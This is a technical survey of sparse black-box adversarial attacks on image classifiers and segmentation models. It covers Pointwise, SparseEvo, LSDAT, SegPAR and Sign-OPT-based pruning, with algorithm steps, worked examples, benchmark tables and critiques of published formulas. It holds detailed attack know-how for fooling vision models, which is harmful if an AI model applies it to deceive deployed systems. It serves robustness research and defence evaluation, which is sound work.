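| SAPF | 91.0% | 3,840.4 | 55.26 | 93.1% | 3,370.8 | 52.83 |
| Homotopy | 87.5% | 802.4 | 42.03 | 89.7% | 769.0 | 45.87 |
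| GreedyFool | 38.8% | 1,127.0 | 5.92 | 45.3% | 1,002.5 | 5.22 |

The closest competitor is the adapted Sparse-RS. It succeeds about as often as SA-MOO, but it changes more pixels and its perturbations have a larger L2 norm in all these tests. Tuning may explain part of the gap, because Williams and Li chose SA-MOO's mutation settings by attacking 100 CIFAR-10 images on one of the networks used in the final tests, while Sparse-RS ran with its original settings.

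The averages include only successful attacks, so they cover different images for different methods. The homotopy attack's low average L2 norm of 4.16 comes from the 23.2% of images on which it succeeded, which were probably easier to attack than average.

Williams and Li also tested a defence that adds random noise to queries. On the conventional ImageNet network, SA-MOO's success rate stayed at 98%, but the average number of changed pixels rose from 113 to 139 and the printed L2 figure more than doubled, from 40.51 to 91.26. The attack still found adversarial images, but the noise made them harder to refine.

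### What the L2 figures measure

The printed L2 figures are too large to be Euclidean norms on the 0-to-1 scale. Changing 24 pixels by the full range in all three channels gives a norm of √72 ≈ 8.5, but some figures for attacks limited to 24 pixels exceed 20.

The printed figures would be consistent with squared norms. A new CIFAR-10 candidate changes about 24 × 3 × 0.7 ≈ 50 values. If the original values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, setting each one to 0 or 1 at random gives an average squared change of 1/3, for a total of about 17. With Pareto ranking and the noise defence, where the search removed hardly any pixels, the printed figures are 17.29 for untargeted attacks and 17.19 for targeted ones. The same calculation gives 105 for ImageNet, where the highest printed figure is 102.45.

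If the figures are squared L2 norms, SA-MOO's typical L2 norm is roughly 2.7 to 3.6 on CIFAR-10, and 6.2 to 6.7 on ImageNet without the noise defence. The Carlini–Wagner L0 attack had similar norms, at 2.1 on CIFAR-10 and 6.8 on ImageNet.

These norms are low only compared with those of other very sparse attacks. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's dense attack reached an L2 norm of 0.29, and Chen and colleagues' dense attack reached 0.56. A typical SA-MOO perturbation would exceed the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5 for L2 attacks and count as a failure.

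### Gradient attacks on a small budget

The gradient attacks do much better when they run to completion. Zhu and colleagues ran targeted attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, keeping the largest change to any value near 0.05. All three attacks below succeeded every time. L0 here counts channel values, not pixels.

| Attack | L0 | L2 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyFool | 289 | 0.606 | 0.43 |
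| SAPF | 518 | 0.362 | 100.15 |
| Homotopy | 165 | 0.580 | 22.64 |

SAPF and the homotopy attack are slow because they need many passes through the network, and a limit of 1,000 queries can cut them off early. SAPF may have problems beyond the query limit. *SAIF* (Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues, 2022) reports that SAPF failed on ImageNet at every tested combination of sparsity and size limits, and that it does not converge when the sparsity limit is tight.

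GreedyFool's results are the hardest to accept as a fair comparison. In Williams and Li's CIFAR-10 tests, it changed an average of 1,000 to 1,016 of the 1,024 pixels. In Dong and colleagues' tests, it fooled a CIFAR-10 network on every image, changing an average of 6 pixels with no cap on the size of each change. That network was not adversarially trained, but GreedyFool also changed nearly every pixel on Williams and Li's conventional network. Its very small L2 figures there resemble those of a dense attack, which suggests a problem with the settings or an unfinished run.

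The results therefore support SA-MOO as an attack for someone who has output scores and few queries, but they don't show that it finds better perturbations than gradient attacks in general. Equal query counts also don't mean equal information, because a gradient gives far more information than a set of scores. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues do not treat score-based attacks such as SA-MOO and Sparse-RS as matched baselines for label-only attacks, because scores provide more information per query than labels. SA-MOO's rule for comparing failed candidates depends on scores, and all failed candidates would tie if only labels were available.

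## Pointwise and SparseEvo: restoring pixels with labels alone

Label-only sparse attacks start from an image that already has a wrong label and make it more like the original, so they don't have to compare failed perturbations. Each query tests whether the label stays wrong when the attacker restores certain pixels to their original values. If it does, the attacker keeps the restoration, which lowers both the L0 and L2 norms of the perturbation. Otherwise, the attacker undoes it.

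### The Pointwise attack

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, introduced the Pointwise attack to test defences. Many earlier defences had only seemed robust because they hid the gradients that attacks relied on, and an attack that uses labels alone is immune to this. Pointwise has three steps:

1. Add salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, until the label changes.
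2. Go through the changed pixels one at a time. Restore each to its original value, query the model, and keep the restoration if the label is still wrong.
3. Repeat step 2 until no pixel can be restored.

The attack has no importance score, so its result depends on the order in which it tests the dimensions. Suppose the noise changes each of the four dimensions in the linear example by 1, lowering the score by 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9, which is 4 more than necessary. If the attack tests the first dimension first, restoring it uses up the surplus, and the other three changes must stay. Starting with any other dimension leaves two changes, the fewest possible when no value can move by more than 1. A random order therefore gives the worse result a quarter of the time. Repeating the attack helps, and Schott and colleagues label their L0 results "10x", which suggests that they ran it ten times per image.

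Restoring some pixels does not shrink the changes to the others, so the version in Foolbox, a library of attacks, also runs a binary search on each dimension by default, between its adversarial and original values. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.pointwise_attack* does this in a second stage, with ten search steps for each value. In the linear example, the order of the searches affects the result. If changes of 1 remain in the first two dimensions, searching the second dimension first reduces its change to 0.5 and the L2 norm to 1.118, the minimum for two dimensions. Starting with the first dimension reduces its change to 0.75, but the second change then has to stay at 1, so the final norm is 1.25.

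The table gives median perturbation sizes on MNIST. ABS, Schott and colleagues' own defence, models what each digit looks like and picks the digit whose model best fits the image. Binary ABS first rounds every pixel to black or white. The Boundary Attack is a dense label-only attack.

| Model | Pixels changed, noise alone | Pixels changed, Pointwise | L2 norm, Pointwise | L2 norm, Boundary Attack |
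|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 44 | 9 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Adversarially trained (L∞) | 13.5 | 4 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| ABS | 182.5 | 22 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Binary ABS | 158.5 | 36.5 | 3.1 | 6.0 |

Fooling the network trained against L∞ perturbations took fewer changed pixels than fooling the undefended one. Pointwise usually gave a larger L2 norm than the Boundary Attack, but on Binary ABS it gave a smaller one. Binary ABS rounds its input, which erases small changes, so a dense perturbation made of them has little effect.

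*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019) also uses Pointwise, because the defence it tests has no gradient to follow. On the ordinary network, Pointwise changes a median of 9 pixels, which the paper describes as comparable to the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack's mean of 8.5. The comparison is loose, since the second figure is a mean rather than a median and is for the easiest target class.

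### Why one test per value is too slow

Salt-and-pepper noise often changes only a small part of an image, so an untargeted attack that starts from it has few values to test. A targeted attack usually starts from a photograph of the target class, which differs from the original almost everywhere. An ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so a budget of 20,000 queries can test only 13% of them once.

The problem is worse for colour images, because Pointwise tests each channel separately and a pixel counts as restored only when all three channels match the original. If the attack restores a random 13.3% of the values, it fully restores about 0.133³, or 0.24%, of the pixels.

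This calculation closely predicts the results for targeted attacks on ImageNet in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022). If every test succeeded, Pointwise would still have 99.97% of the pixels changed after 10,000 queries and 99.77% after 20,000. The measured medians were 99.97% and 99.75%. Pointwise therefore ran out of queries while nearly all of its restorations were still succeeding.

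### SparseEvo: masks and copied colours

Vo and colleagues' own attack, SparseEvo, restores many pixels per query and treats a pixel's three channels together. Each candidate is a binary mask v with one entry per pixel. If x is the original image and x′ the starting image, the candidate image is

x̃ᵢ = (1 − vᵢ)xᵢ + vᵢx′ᵢ.

Each pixel i keeps its original colour if vᵢ = 0 and takes its colour from the starting image if vᵢ = 1. For a targeted attack, the starting image is a random, correctly classified picture of the target class. For an untargeted attack, it is the original image with salt-and-pepper noise added.

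The attack keeps ten candidates and works as follows:

1. **Initialisation:** Set the mask to 1 wherever the two images differ. Create each candidate by switching off a few random pixels, 4 on CIFAR-10 or 200 on ImageNet, and draw again if the wrong label is lost.
2. **Recombination:** Pick two candidates at random, excluding the best, and mix them by taking each entry from one or the other with equal probability. Then take the best candidate and switch off every pixel that is off in the mixture.
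3. **Mutation:** Switch off a random share of the pixels that are still on. The share ranges from 0.1% for targeted attacks on ImageNet to 4% for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10.
4. **Fitness:** Query the model on the resulting image. Its fitness is its L2 distance from the original if the label is wrong (or, in a targeted attack, if it is the target label), and infinity otherwise. Lower is better.
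5. **Selection:** If the new candidate is fitter than the worst of the ten, replace the worst with it.

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat, at a cost of one query per round.

SparseEvo's fitness function includes the L2 norm, although Vo and colleagues' stated goal is to change the fewest pixels. They found that the L2 norm worked better than the sum of the absolute changes. However, the choice of norm has little effect in the published algorithm. Recombination and mutation can only restore pixels, so a new candidate's changed pixels are always a subset of the best candidate's. If the new candidate restores at least one more pixel and keeps the wrong label, both its L0 and L2 norms are smaller than the best candidate's. The L2 norm makes a difference only among the ten initial candidates, which all change the same number of pixels.

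The same property makes recombination useless after the early rounds. Once new candidates have taken nine of the ten places, all the others include every pixel that the best one changes, so mixing any two candidates still changes all of those pixels. From that point, SparseEvo only removes a random batch of pixels from the perturbation and keeps the result if the adversarial label remains. Like the Carlini–Wagner loop, it never puts a removed pixel back into the perturbation.

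Much of SparseEvo's speed comes from restoring pixels in batches. In a targeted attack on ImageNet, each mutation removes about 50 pixels from the mask at first and fewer as the mask shrinks. About 3,900 successful rounds are enough to reduce the number of changed pixels from 50,176 to 1,000, while 3,900 successful Pointwise tests restore only 3,900 of the image's 150,528 values.

Copying colours also shrinks the search, from 150,528 adjustable values to 50,176 yes-or-no choices, but the attacker can no longer control the size of each change. Like SA-MOO, SparseEvo can only restore whole pixels, so it cannot shrink a change that is larger than necessary.

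### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Vo and colleagues attacked ResNets, a common type of convolutional network, using 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 200 from ImageNet. Their targeted tests used nine target classes per CIFAR-10 image and five per ImageNet image. The table shows results for the larger of the two query budgets in each test. PGD0 uses gradients and had no query limit.

| Test | Attack | Queries | Median share of pixels changed | Approximate pixels | Success rate |
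|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Pointwise | 500 | 0.78% | 8 | 96.2% |
| | SparseEvo | 500 | 0.49% | 5 | 99.2% |
| | PGD0 | No limit | 0.59% | 6 | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Pointwise | 2,000 | 78.63% | 805 | 0.0% |
| | SparseEvo | 2,000 | 2.51% | 26 | 99.6% |
| | PGD0 | No limit | 7.03% | 72 | 99.8% |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Pointwise | 5,000 | 0.12% | 60 | 77.0% |
| | SparseEvo | 5,000 | 0.08% | 40 | 99.0% |
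| | PGD0 | No limit | 0.05% | 25 | 100% |
| ImageNet, targeted | Pointwise | 20,000 | 99.75% | 50,050 | 0.0% |
| | SparseEvo | 20,000 | 0.76% | 381 | 99.1% |
| | PGD0 | No limit | 0.61% | 306 | 99.0% |

An attack counts as a success if it changes fewer pixels than a set threshold, but Vo and colleagues' summary table does not give the threshold for these rates, so the medians are easier to interpret.

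Pointwise is competitive in untargeted attacks but fails in targeted ones. In the hardest test, targeted attacks on ImageNet, SparseEvo needs most of its query budget. After 10,000 queries, it still changed a median of 5.11% of the pixels, or about 2,560, and succeeded on 48.5% of attempts. In the untargeted tests, its medians had reached their final values by 200 queries on CIFAR-10 and 2,000 on ImageNet.

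SparseEvo changed about a third as many pixels as PGD0 in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, even though PGD0 uses gradients. This result reflects PGD0's weakness more than the value of labels, since PGD0 did much worse than newer gradient attacks in Cinà and colleagues' tests. SparseEvo's lead over Pointwise was smaller on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where the two did about equally well after 200 queries in untargeted attacks and SparseEvo did better after 500.

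Vo and colleagues do not report L2 norms, which are probably large. If the colour values in the two photographs were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average squared difference would be 1/6. Copying 381 pixels would give an L2 norm of about √(381 × 3/6) ≈ 14, compared with the limit of 3.0 common in L2 tests on ImageNet.

Vo and colleagues tested whether batching alone could make Pointwise effective by having it restore several values per query. These are the mean shares of pixels still changed in targeted attacks on 100 pairs of ImageNet images.

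| Attack | 2,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, 1 value per query | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pointwise, 8 values | 100% | 94% | 35% |
| Pointwise, 32 values | 95% | 54% | 42% |
| Pointwise, 128 values | 77% | 67% | 52% |
| SparseEvo | 46% | 8% | 1% |

Large batches make fast progress at first but then stall, because a test fails if even one value in the batch is necessary for the attack. Small batches start slowly but eventually restore more values. SparseEvo's batches shrink along with the mask, so it does not need a fixed batch size. Both attacks later served as baselines for RLGPA, Zhou and colleagues' 2026 method, which learns which dimensions to restore.

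### ResNet and the vision transformer

Vo and colleagues also compared a ResNet with a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and calculates how they relate to each other. The table gives each network's accuracy on 100 ImageNet images after the attack, so lower accuracy means a more successful attack. The limit is the largest share of pixels the attacker may change.

| Test | Limit | Attack | Queries | ResNet | Transformer |
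|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0.2% | SparseEvo | 2,000 | 20% | 45% |
| | 0.2% | SparseEvo | 5,000 | 17% | 35% |
| | 0.2% | PGD0 | No limit | 5% | 31% |
| Untargeted | 0.4% | SparseEvo | 2,000 | 5% | 25% |
| | 0.4% | SparseEvo | 5,000 | 0% | 7% |
| | 0.4% | PGD0 | No limit | 0% | 14% |
| Targeted | 2% | SparseEvo | 10,000 | 66.8% | 20% |
| | 2% | SparseEvo | 20,000 | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| | 2% | PGD0 | No limit | 2.0% | 4.4% |

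Vo and colleagues conclude that the transformer is less vulnerable overall. That holds for untargeted attacks, but the ResNet is less vulnerable to targeted attacks with 10,000 queries. With 20,000 queries both networks fail almost completely, so the ResNet only took longer to attack.

### Projecting a dense attack onto a few pixels

Projection turns the dense attack PGD into the sparse attack PGD0, and Vo and colleagues tested whether it could do the same for a dense label-only attack. They chose HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA), by Chen and colleagues, which estimates a gradient direction from labels, takes a step and uses binary search to return to the decision boundary. The modified version, L0-HSJA, adds a projection to each iteration:

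1. Sort the pixels of HSJA's adversarial image by how much they differ from the original.
2. Keep k of them and restore the rest. Use binary search to find the smallest k that preserves the wrong label.
3. Start the next HSJA iteration from this projected image.

The table gives the mean share of pixels changed in targeted attacks on 100 pairs of CIFAR-10 images.

| Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |
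|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0-HSJA | 82% | 95% | 92% | 95% | 94% |
| SparseEvo | 36% | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Vo and colleagues attribute the failure to the many queries each projection uses and to HSJA then changing the whole image again. The number of queries is unlikely to be the main problem, because a binary search over 1,024 pixels takes only about ten queries, and L0-HSJA changed more pixels after 20,000 queries than after 500.

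A lack of slack is a better explanation. HSJA moves its image back to the boundary and tries to minimize the L2 norm. The closer it gets to the dense minimum, the fewer pixels it can restore without losing the wrong label. In the linear example, it could restore nothing from the dense minimum, so the smallest workable k is 4. Enlarging the perturbation first would create slack, but L0-HSJA has no such step. The rise from 82% to more than 90% fits this explanation, since HSJA had more slack to remove early in the search.

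PGD0 works with the same kind of projection because its image does not have to be misclassified after every step, and later gradient steps can enlarge the remaining changes. L0-HSJA needs an adversarial image to continue from, so it has to keep enough changed pixels for the image to stay adversarial.

In describing the experiment, Vo and colleagues write that they keep the k pixels that differ least from the original, which would mean restoring the largest changes first. In the linear example, an attacker who did this would have to multiply the dense minimum by almost 2.8 before dropping even one dimension. However, Vo and colleagues also say that the projection follows PGD0, which keeps the largest changes when no value needs clipping, so the wording may be a slip. Either way, the experiment shows that projecting an image at the boundary works badly, but it does not test pruning a dense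 perturbation that has slack.

### LSDAT: choosing the pixels from two images

SparseEvo starts with nearly every pixel changed and searches for those it can restore. *LSDAT* (Esmaeili, Edraki and colleagues, 2021) restricts the search before making any queries. It splits both the original image and an image with a different label into a low-rank part, which holds smooth or repetitive background, and a sparse part, which holds edges and other details in relatively few pixels. It calls the two sparse parts Sₒ and Sₐ, respectively.

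The attack keeps the original image's background unchanged and moves its sparse part in small steps from Sₒ towards Sₐ. At each step, it projects the change onto the chosen L0, L2 or L∞ limit and queries the model. If the label does not change within a set number of steps, the attack tries another image, up to 100 in all. One version picks these images at random, and another first tries those that worked in earlier attacks.

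Esmaeili and colleagues compared LSDAT with GeoDA, another label-only attack, on a ResNet using 500 ImageNet images. GeoDA used 500 queries per image. LSDAT's query counts are averages over only its successful attacks.

| Share of values changed | GeoDA, success rate | LSDAT, random images | Queries | LSDAT, earlier successes first | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.29% | 88.4% | 85.2% | 12.6 | 90.0% | 8.3 |
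| 1.00% | 47.0% | 60.6% | 17.6 | 64.0% | 12.2 |
| 0.50% | 30.0% | 49.8% | 24.2 | 51.2% | 17.2 |

LSDAT needs very few queries because it stops at the first wrong label, without checking which changes it could undo. SparseEvo used thousands of queries on ImageNet but changed only 0.08% of the pixels in a typical untargeted attack. LSDAT's tests limited one norm at a time, so its L0 results do not show whether the L2 norm was small.

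### SegPAR: sparse attacks on image segmentation

A segmentation model labels every pixel, for example as road, car or pedestrian, so an attack has no single wrong label to preserve. In August 2026, Song and colleagues adapted Pointwise and SparseEvo for segmentation by measuring the share of pixels whose predicted label had changed. The adapted attacks keep a restoration only if this share stays above a threshold.

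Their own attack, SegPAR, adds changes instead of restoring pixels. During the attack, it trains a small network to choose pixels separately within the region of each predicted class, and sets each colour channel of those pixels to its minimum or maximum. Its reward is the net increase in pixels whose labels differ from the original prediction. An earlier reward counted any change of label between steps, including changes that restored a correct label.

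Song and colleagues attacked 100 street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, using 1,000 queries per image. They measured accuracy with mean intersection over union, which compares the predicted and true regions for each class and equals 1 when they match exactly. PSPNet is a convolutional network, and SegFormer is a transformer.

| Attack | PSPNet, accuracy | PSPNet, pixels changed | SegFormer, accuracy | SegFormer, pixels changed |
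|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.793 | 0% | 0.802 | 0% |
| Pointwise | 0.391 | 5.78% | 0.594 | 10.51% |
| SparseEvo | 0.246 | 4.50% | 0.602 | 5.30% |
| SegPAR | 0.057 | 3.53% | 0.341 | 3.96% |

The small budget favours SegPAR because attacks that restore pixels start from a heavily changed image and have to undo most of the changes before the perturbation becomes sparse. A label-only attacker also learns far more from a segmentation model than from an ordinary classifier, since each query returns a label for every pixel. The attacker can therefore measure partial progress, much as a score-based attacker can. SegPAR limits the number of changed pixels but not the L2 norm, which tends to be large because SegPAR changes colours across their full range.

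## The dimension unimportance matrix: scoring dimensions from labels

Pointwise and SparseEvo start from a heavily changed image, so the few changes that remain at the end can be large. Zhou and colleagues' 2024 attack instead starts from a dense perturbation with a small L2 norm and prunes it. Vo and colleagues' L0-HSJA also pruned a dense perturbation, but it ranked pixels by the size of their changes. Zhou and colleagues' attack uses part of its query budget to estimate which dimensions the perturbation doesn't need. It stores these estimates in a "dimension unimportance matrix", with one score per dimension. A higher score means the attacker is more likely to be able to restore that dimension to its original value and keep the wrong label.

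The attack has three stages:

1. Run Sign-OPT, a dense label-only attack, for three quarters of the query budget.
2. Use the remaining quarter to test what happens when P random dimensions return to their original values, and score every dimension from the results.
3. Use binary search to find a cut-off score, and restore every dimension that scores above it.

Sign-OPT uses 3,000 of a 4,000-query budget, and scoring uses the other 1,000. Sign-OPT can shrink the changes but leaves nearly all dimensions changed. The later stages reduce the number of changed dimensions without resizing the remaining changes.

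### Sign-OPT

Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, search for a direction instead of an image. For a direction θ, they define g(θ) as the distance from the original image x to the nearest wrong label along θ:

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which C(x + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ y.

Here C gives the model's label and y is the original label. In a targeted attack, the model's label must equal the target. The perturbation g(θ)θ/‖θ‖ has an L2 norm of g(θ), so the best direction is the one with the smallest g.

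This definition comes from OPT, a 2018 attack by Cheng and colleagues. Unlike the label, the distance to the boundary usually changes smoothly as the direction turns, so an optimiser can use its slope to reduce it. OPT estimates the slope by measuring g for the current direction, θ, and for a slightly different one, θ + εu, where u is random and ε is small. Each measurement requires a binary search, which can use tens of queries.

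Sign-OPT needs only one query per random direction because it checks whether g rises or falls, without measuring by how much. The attacker queries the point at the old distance along the new direction:

x + g(θ)(θ + εu)/‖θ + εu‖.

The sign of the change in g is −1 if the label there is wrong, because the new direction reaches the boundary sooner, and +1 if the original label remains.

For the linear classifier with weights (4, 2, 2, 1) and an original score of 5, the boundary is 1.111 away if the attacker changes all four dimensions equally, each in the direction that lowers the score. Increasing the first entry by 10% gives the direction (1.1, 1, 1, 1). At a distance of 1.111 along it, the score falls by 5.09, which is enough to make the classifier mislabel the input, so the new direction is better. If the attacker increases the fourth entry instead, the score falls by only 4.93 at the same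 distance and the label doesn't change, so this direction is worse.

The attack repeats the test for Q random directions u₁, …, u_Q and adds up the results:

ĝ = Σ sign(g(θ + εu_q) − g(θ)) u_q.

The attack then moves from θ to θ − ηĝ, choosing the step size η with a line search and measuring the new distance with a binary search. Cheng and colleagues start from the best of 100 random directions or, in a targeted attack, from 100 training images of the target class. They set Q to 200 because smaller values made the estimates too noisy and larger ones made each update use too many queries. At that setting, 3,000 queries allow fewer than 15 updates.

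Each update is also imprecise. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, derive how closely a sign-based estimate matches the true gradient. If the attacker tests q perpendicular random directions in n dimensions, the average squared cosine of the angle between the two is

(1 + (2/π)(q − 1))/n.

A cosine of 1 would mean a perfect estimate. With 200 directions, the formula gives typical cosines of 0.40 on MNIST, 0.20 on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 on ImageNet. Exact slopes for the same directions would raise the squared cosine to q/n, so using only the signs lowers it by about 36%. This loss is small given that an attacker would need a binary search to measure each slope.

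Cheng and colleagues found that Sign-OPT needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries than earlier attacks. They also tried a more careful way to combine the signs, finding the shortest vector consistent with all of them, but it performed about the same. Their convergence proof includes an error term that more updates don't reduce; it shrinks only as Q grows. In their experiments, though, Q affected the attack's speed but not the final distance it reached.

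Later attacks improve on Sign-OPT's updates. Xu and colleagues add momentum and, in one version, gradients from other models. These attacks also produce dense perturbations, so they could replace Sign-OPT in the first stage.

### Where the room for pruning comes from

Sign-OPT ends with a binary search that stops just past the decision boundary, so a slightly smaller perturbation in the same direction would fail. If the perturbation were L2-optimal, resetting any perturbed dimension to its original value would bring back the original label. Pruning can work only because Sign-OPT's perturbation is far from optimal. An untargeted attack starts from random noise, in which about half the changes move the score in the wrong direction, and a few imprecise updates correct only some of them.

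Suppose that Sign-OPT reaches the boundary of the linear example with changes of 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and −1.0, where the minus sign marks a change that raises the score. Together they lower the score by 4.0 + 1.6 + 0.4 − 1.0 = 5.0, which is exactly the reduction needed. Restoring the fourth dimension to its original value increases the reduction to 6.0. The third can then be restored as well, because the remaining two changes still lower the score by 5.6. The L0 norm falls from 4 to 2 and the L2 norm from 1.64 to 1.28.

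A longer Sign-OPT run leaves fewer harmful changes to prune. Zhou and colleagues similarly attribute the smaller reductions they see with larger query budgets to a more accurate gradient estimate, which leaves fewer dimensions to remove.

### Signed masks and weights

Let θ₀ be the direction that Sign-OPT finds, scaled to length 1, and let λ₀ be the distance from x to the boundary along θ₀. For each test i, the attacker draws a random mask ωᵢ that is 0 in the P dimensions to restore and 1 elsewhere. The attacker then queries x + λ₀(ωᵢ ⊙ θ₀), where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

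The result becomes a signed mask Sᵢ. Write R(ωᵢ) for the mask with its zeros and ones swapped, so that it marks the restored dimensions with a 1. Then

- Sᵢ = R(ωᵢ) if the label is still wrong;
- Sᵢ = −R(ωᵢ) if the original label returns.

For example, a test that restores dimensions 2 and 4 gives (0, 1, 0, 1) if the attack still succeeds and (0, −1, 0, −1) if it doesn't. Every test starts from the complete perturbation, which stays the same until the cut-off stage. Pointwise and SparseEvo instead keep each successful restoration.

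Zhou and colleagues then weight each test by how much of the perturbation it removed. Let rᵢ be the L2 norm of the removed part. They rescale these norms to run from 0 to 1, separately for the two kinds of outcome:

- if the label stays wrong, αᵢ = (rᵢ − r_min)/(r_max − r_min);
- if the original label returns, αᵢ = (r_max − rᵢ)/(r_max − r_min).

The minimum and maximum cover only tests with the same outcome. The final scores are β = Σᵢ αᵢSᵢ.

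Suppose three tests remove parts of the perturbation with norms of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. If the label stays wrong in all three, their weights are 0, 0.5 and 1. If the original label returns in all three, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0. If an attack still works after a large part of its perturbation is removed, that is good evidence that the part was unnecessary, while surviving a small loss is less surprising. Removing a large part would often break the attack anyway, but if removing a small part breaks it, that part probably contained something important.

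The weights also favour removing large changes. A dimension with a large change increases the norm of every removed part that includes it, so its harmless removals count for more and its failures count for less, both of which raise its unimportance score. Zhou and colleagues add the weights to reduce the L2 norm, and undoing a large change reduces it most. This works well when the large change is useless noise, but in an L2-optimal perturbation of a linear classifier, the largest changes are the most important.

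### The cut-off

The last stage looks for a threshold t. The attacker restores every dimension with a score above t, leaves the others perturbed and queries the model. If the label is still wrong, the search tries a lower threshold, which restores more dimensions; otherwise it tries a higher one. The search stops when the interval is narrower than 10⁻⁶ and keeps its upper end, where the perturbation is adversarial.

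If the scores span a range of 10, this takes about 24 queries. A search over the sorted list of dimensions would take about 10 queries on MNIST and 18 on ImageNet. In the published pseudocode, Sign-OPT and scoring already use the whole budget, so these queries appear to exceed it.

Zhou and colleagues assume that the perturbation is adversarial for every threshold at or above t and for none below it. The binary search in the spiking-network attack relies on the same assumption, but the assumption is riskier here because the perturbation contains harmful changes. In the example that ended at the boundary, suppose noisy scores rank dimension 3 as the least important, followed by dimension 4. Restoring only dimension 3 removes a helpful change and brings back the original label. Restoring both keeps the perturbation adversarial, because the change to dimension 4 was harmful. If the search first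 tests restoring only dimension 3, it moves on to higher thresholds and restores nothing.

The published method also has no final step that shrinks the pruned perturbation to the boundary. In the same example, the two remaining changes lower the score by 5.6 when 5.0 is enough. Shrinking them would reduce the L2 norm from 1.28 to 1.14.

### Errors in the printed formulas

Anyone who implements the attack from the paper has to correct some of its formulas. Zhou and colleagues define the removed part as

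γᵢ = R(ωᵢ) · θ₀*, with θ₀* = θ₀ · ωᵢ.

Here θ₀* is the direction after the removal, so it is already zero wherever R(ωᵢ) is 1, and the product is zero in every dimension. All the removed norms would then be zero too, and computing the weights would require dividing zero by zero. They describe γᵢ as the data set to zero in that test, which makes sense only with the original direction, so the formula should read γᵢ = R(ωᵢ) · θ₀.

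The formula for the final score multiplies the signed masks by γ, although the text defines α as the weight. The pseudocode resolves this discrepancy by replacing the stored norms with their rescaled values before summing the masks.

The description of the binary search also swaps the bounds, setting the upper bound to the smallest score and the lower bound to the largest. The update rule lowers the upper bound after each success, which works only if the bounds are the other way round.

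The weights are undefined when r_max equals r_min, which happens if all the tests with a given outcome remove parts of equal norm or if there is only one such test. Zhou and colleagues give no rule for this case.

### The linear example

The linear classifier's L2-optimal perturbation, enlarged by 30% as before, lowers the score by 1.50 more than necessary. Its four changes contribute 4.16, 1.04, 1.04 and 0.26 to the total decrease. Suppose the attacker tests each pair of dimensions once and leaves out the weights.

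| Dimensions restored | Effect removed | Label still wrong? | Signed mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5.20 | No | (−1, −1, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 3 | 5.20 | No | (−1, 0, −1, 0) |
| 1 and 4 | 4.42 | No | (−1, 0, 0, −1) |
| 2 and 3 | 2.08 | No | (0, −1, −1, 0) |
| 2 and 4 | 1.30 | Yes | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| 3 and 4 | 1.30 | Yes | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| **Score** | | | **(−3, −1, −1, +1)** |

The unimportance scores correctly rank dimension 1 as the most important and dimension 4 as the least. A threshold between −1 and 1 restores dimension 4, and the other three changes still lower the score by 6.24. Any lower threshold that restores dimension 2 also restores dimension 3, because they have the same unimportance score. Only the change to dimension 1 would then remain, and it lowers the score by 4.16, which is not enough. The attack therefore ends with three changed dimensions, although changing dimensions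 1 and 2 alone would lower the score by 5.20.

The perturbation also keeps its excess size. Its L2 norm is 1.27, while shrinking it to the boundary would give 1.02.

Random sampling can break the tie. If the attacker does not sample the pair of dimensions 2 and 4, the scores become −3, −2, −1 and 0. The search can then restore dimensions 4 and 3, which leaves the best two. Testing one dimension at a time would do worse than testing pairs, because restoring dimension 2, 3 or 4 alone is harmless. All three would tie, and the attack could not restore all of them.

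The weights would not help in this example. The two successful tests removed parts of equal norm, so their weights are undefined. Among the failures, the test of dimensions 2 and 3 gets a weight of 1 because it removed the smallest part. The test of dimensions 1 and 4 gets 0.21, and the other two get 0. Failures would therefore lower the scores of dimensions 2 and 3 by 1 each, but lower the score of dimension 1, the most important, by only 0.21.

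A perturbation from Sign-OPT would have much less slack than this enlarged one. For the earlier perturbation, with changes of 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and −1.0, testing every pair gives scores of −3, −3, −1 and −1. The search then restores dimensions 3 and 4, leaving the best two perturbed.

### How noisy the scores are

Four dimensions have only six pairs, so the attacker can test them all, but a real image has far more possible groups than the attacker can query. With K tests of P dimensions each, a dimension is tested KP/n times on average, where n is the total number of dimensions. The table uses K = 1,000 and the values of P that Zhou and colleagues chose.

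| Dataset | Dimensions | P | Tests per dimension | Dimensions never tested | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 12.8 | 0 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 3.3 | about 120 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 500 | 3.3 | about 5,400 | 0.06 |

If P counts whole pixels instead of colour values, the averages for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rise to about 10.

Three tests are often too few to compare two dimensions. Suppose restoring one dimension leaves the label wrong in 60% of tests and restoring another does so in 40%. After three tests of each, ranking them by simple counts is correct 54% of the time, gives a tie 28% of the time and is incorrect 18% of the time. With 13 tests of each, the ranking is correct about 80% of the time.

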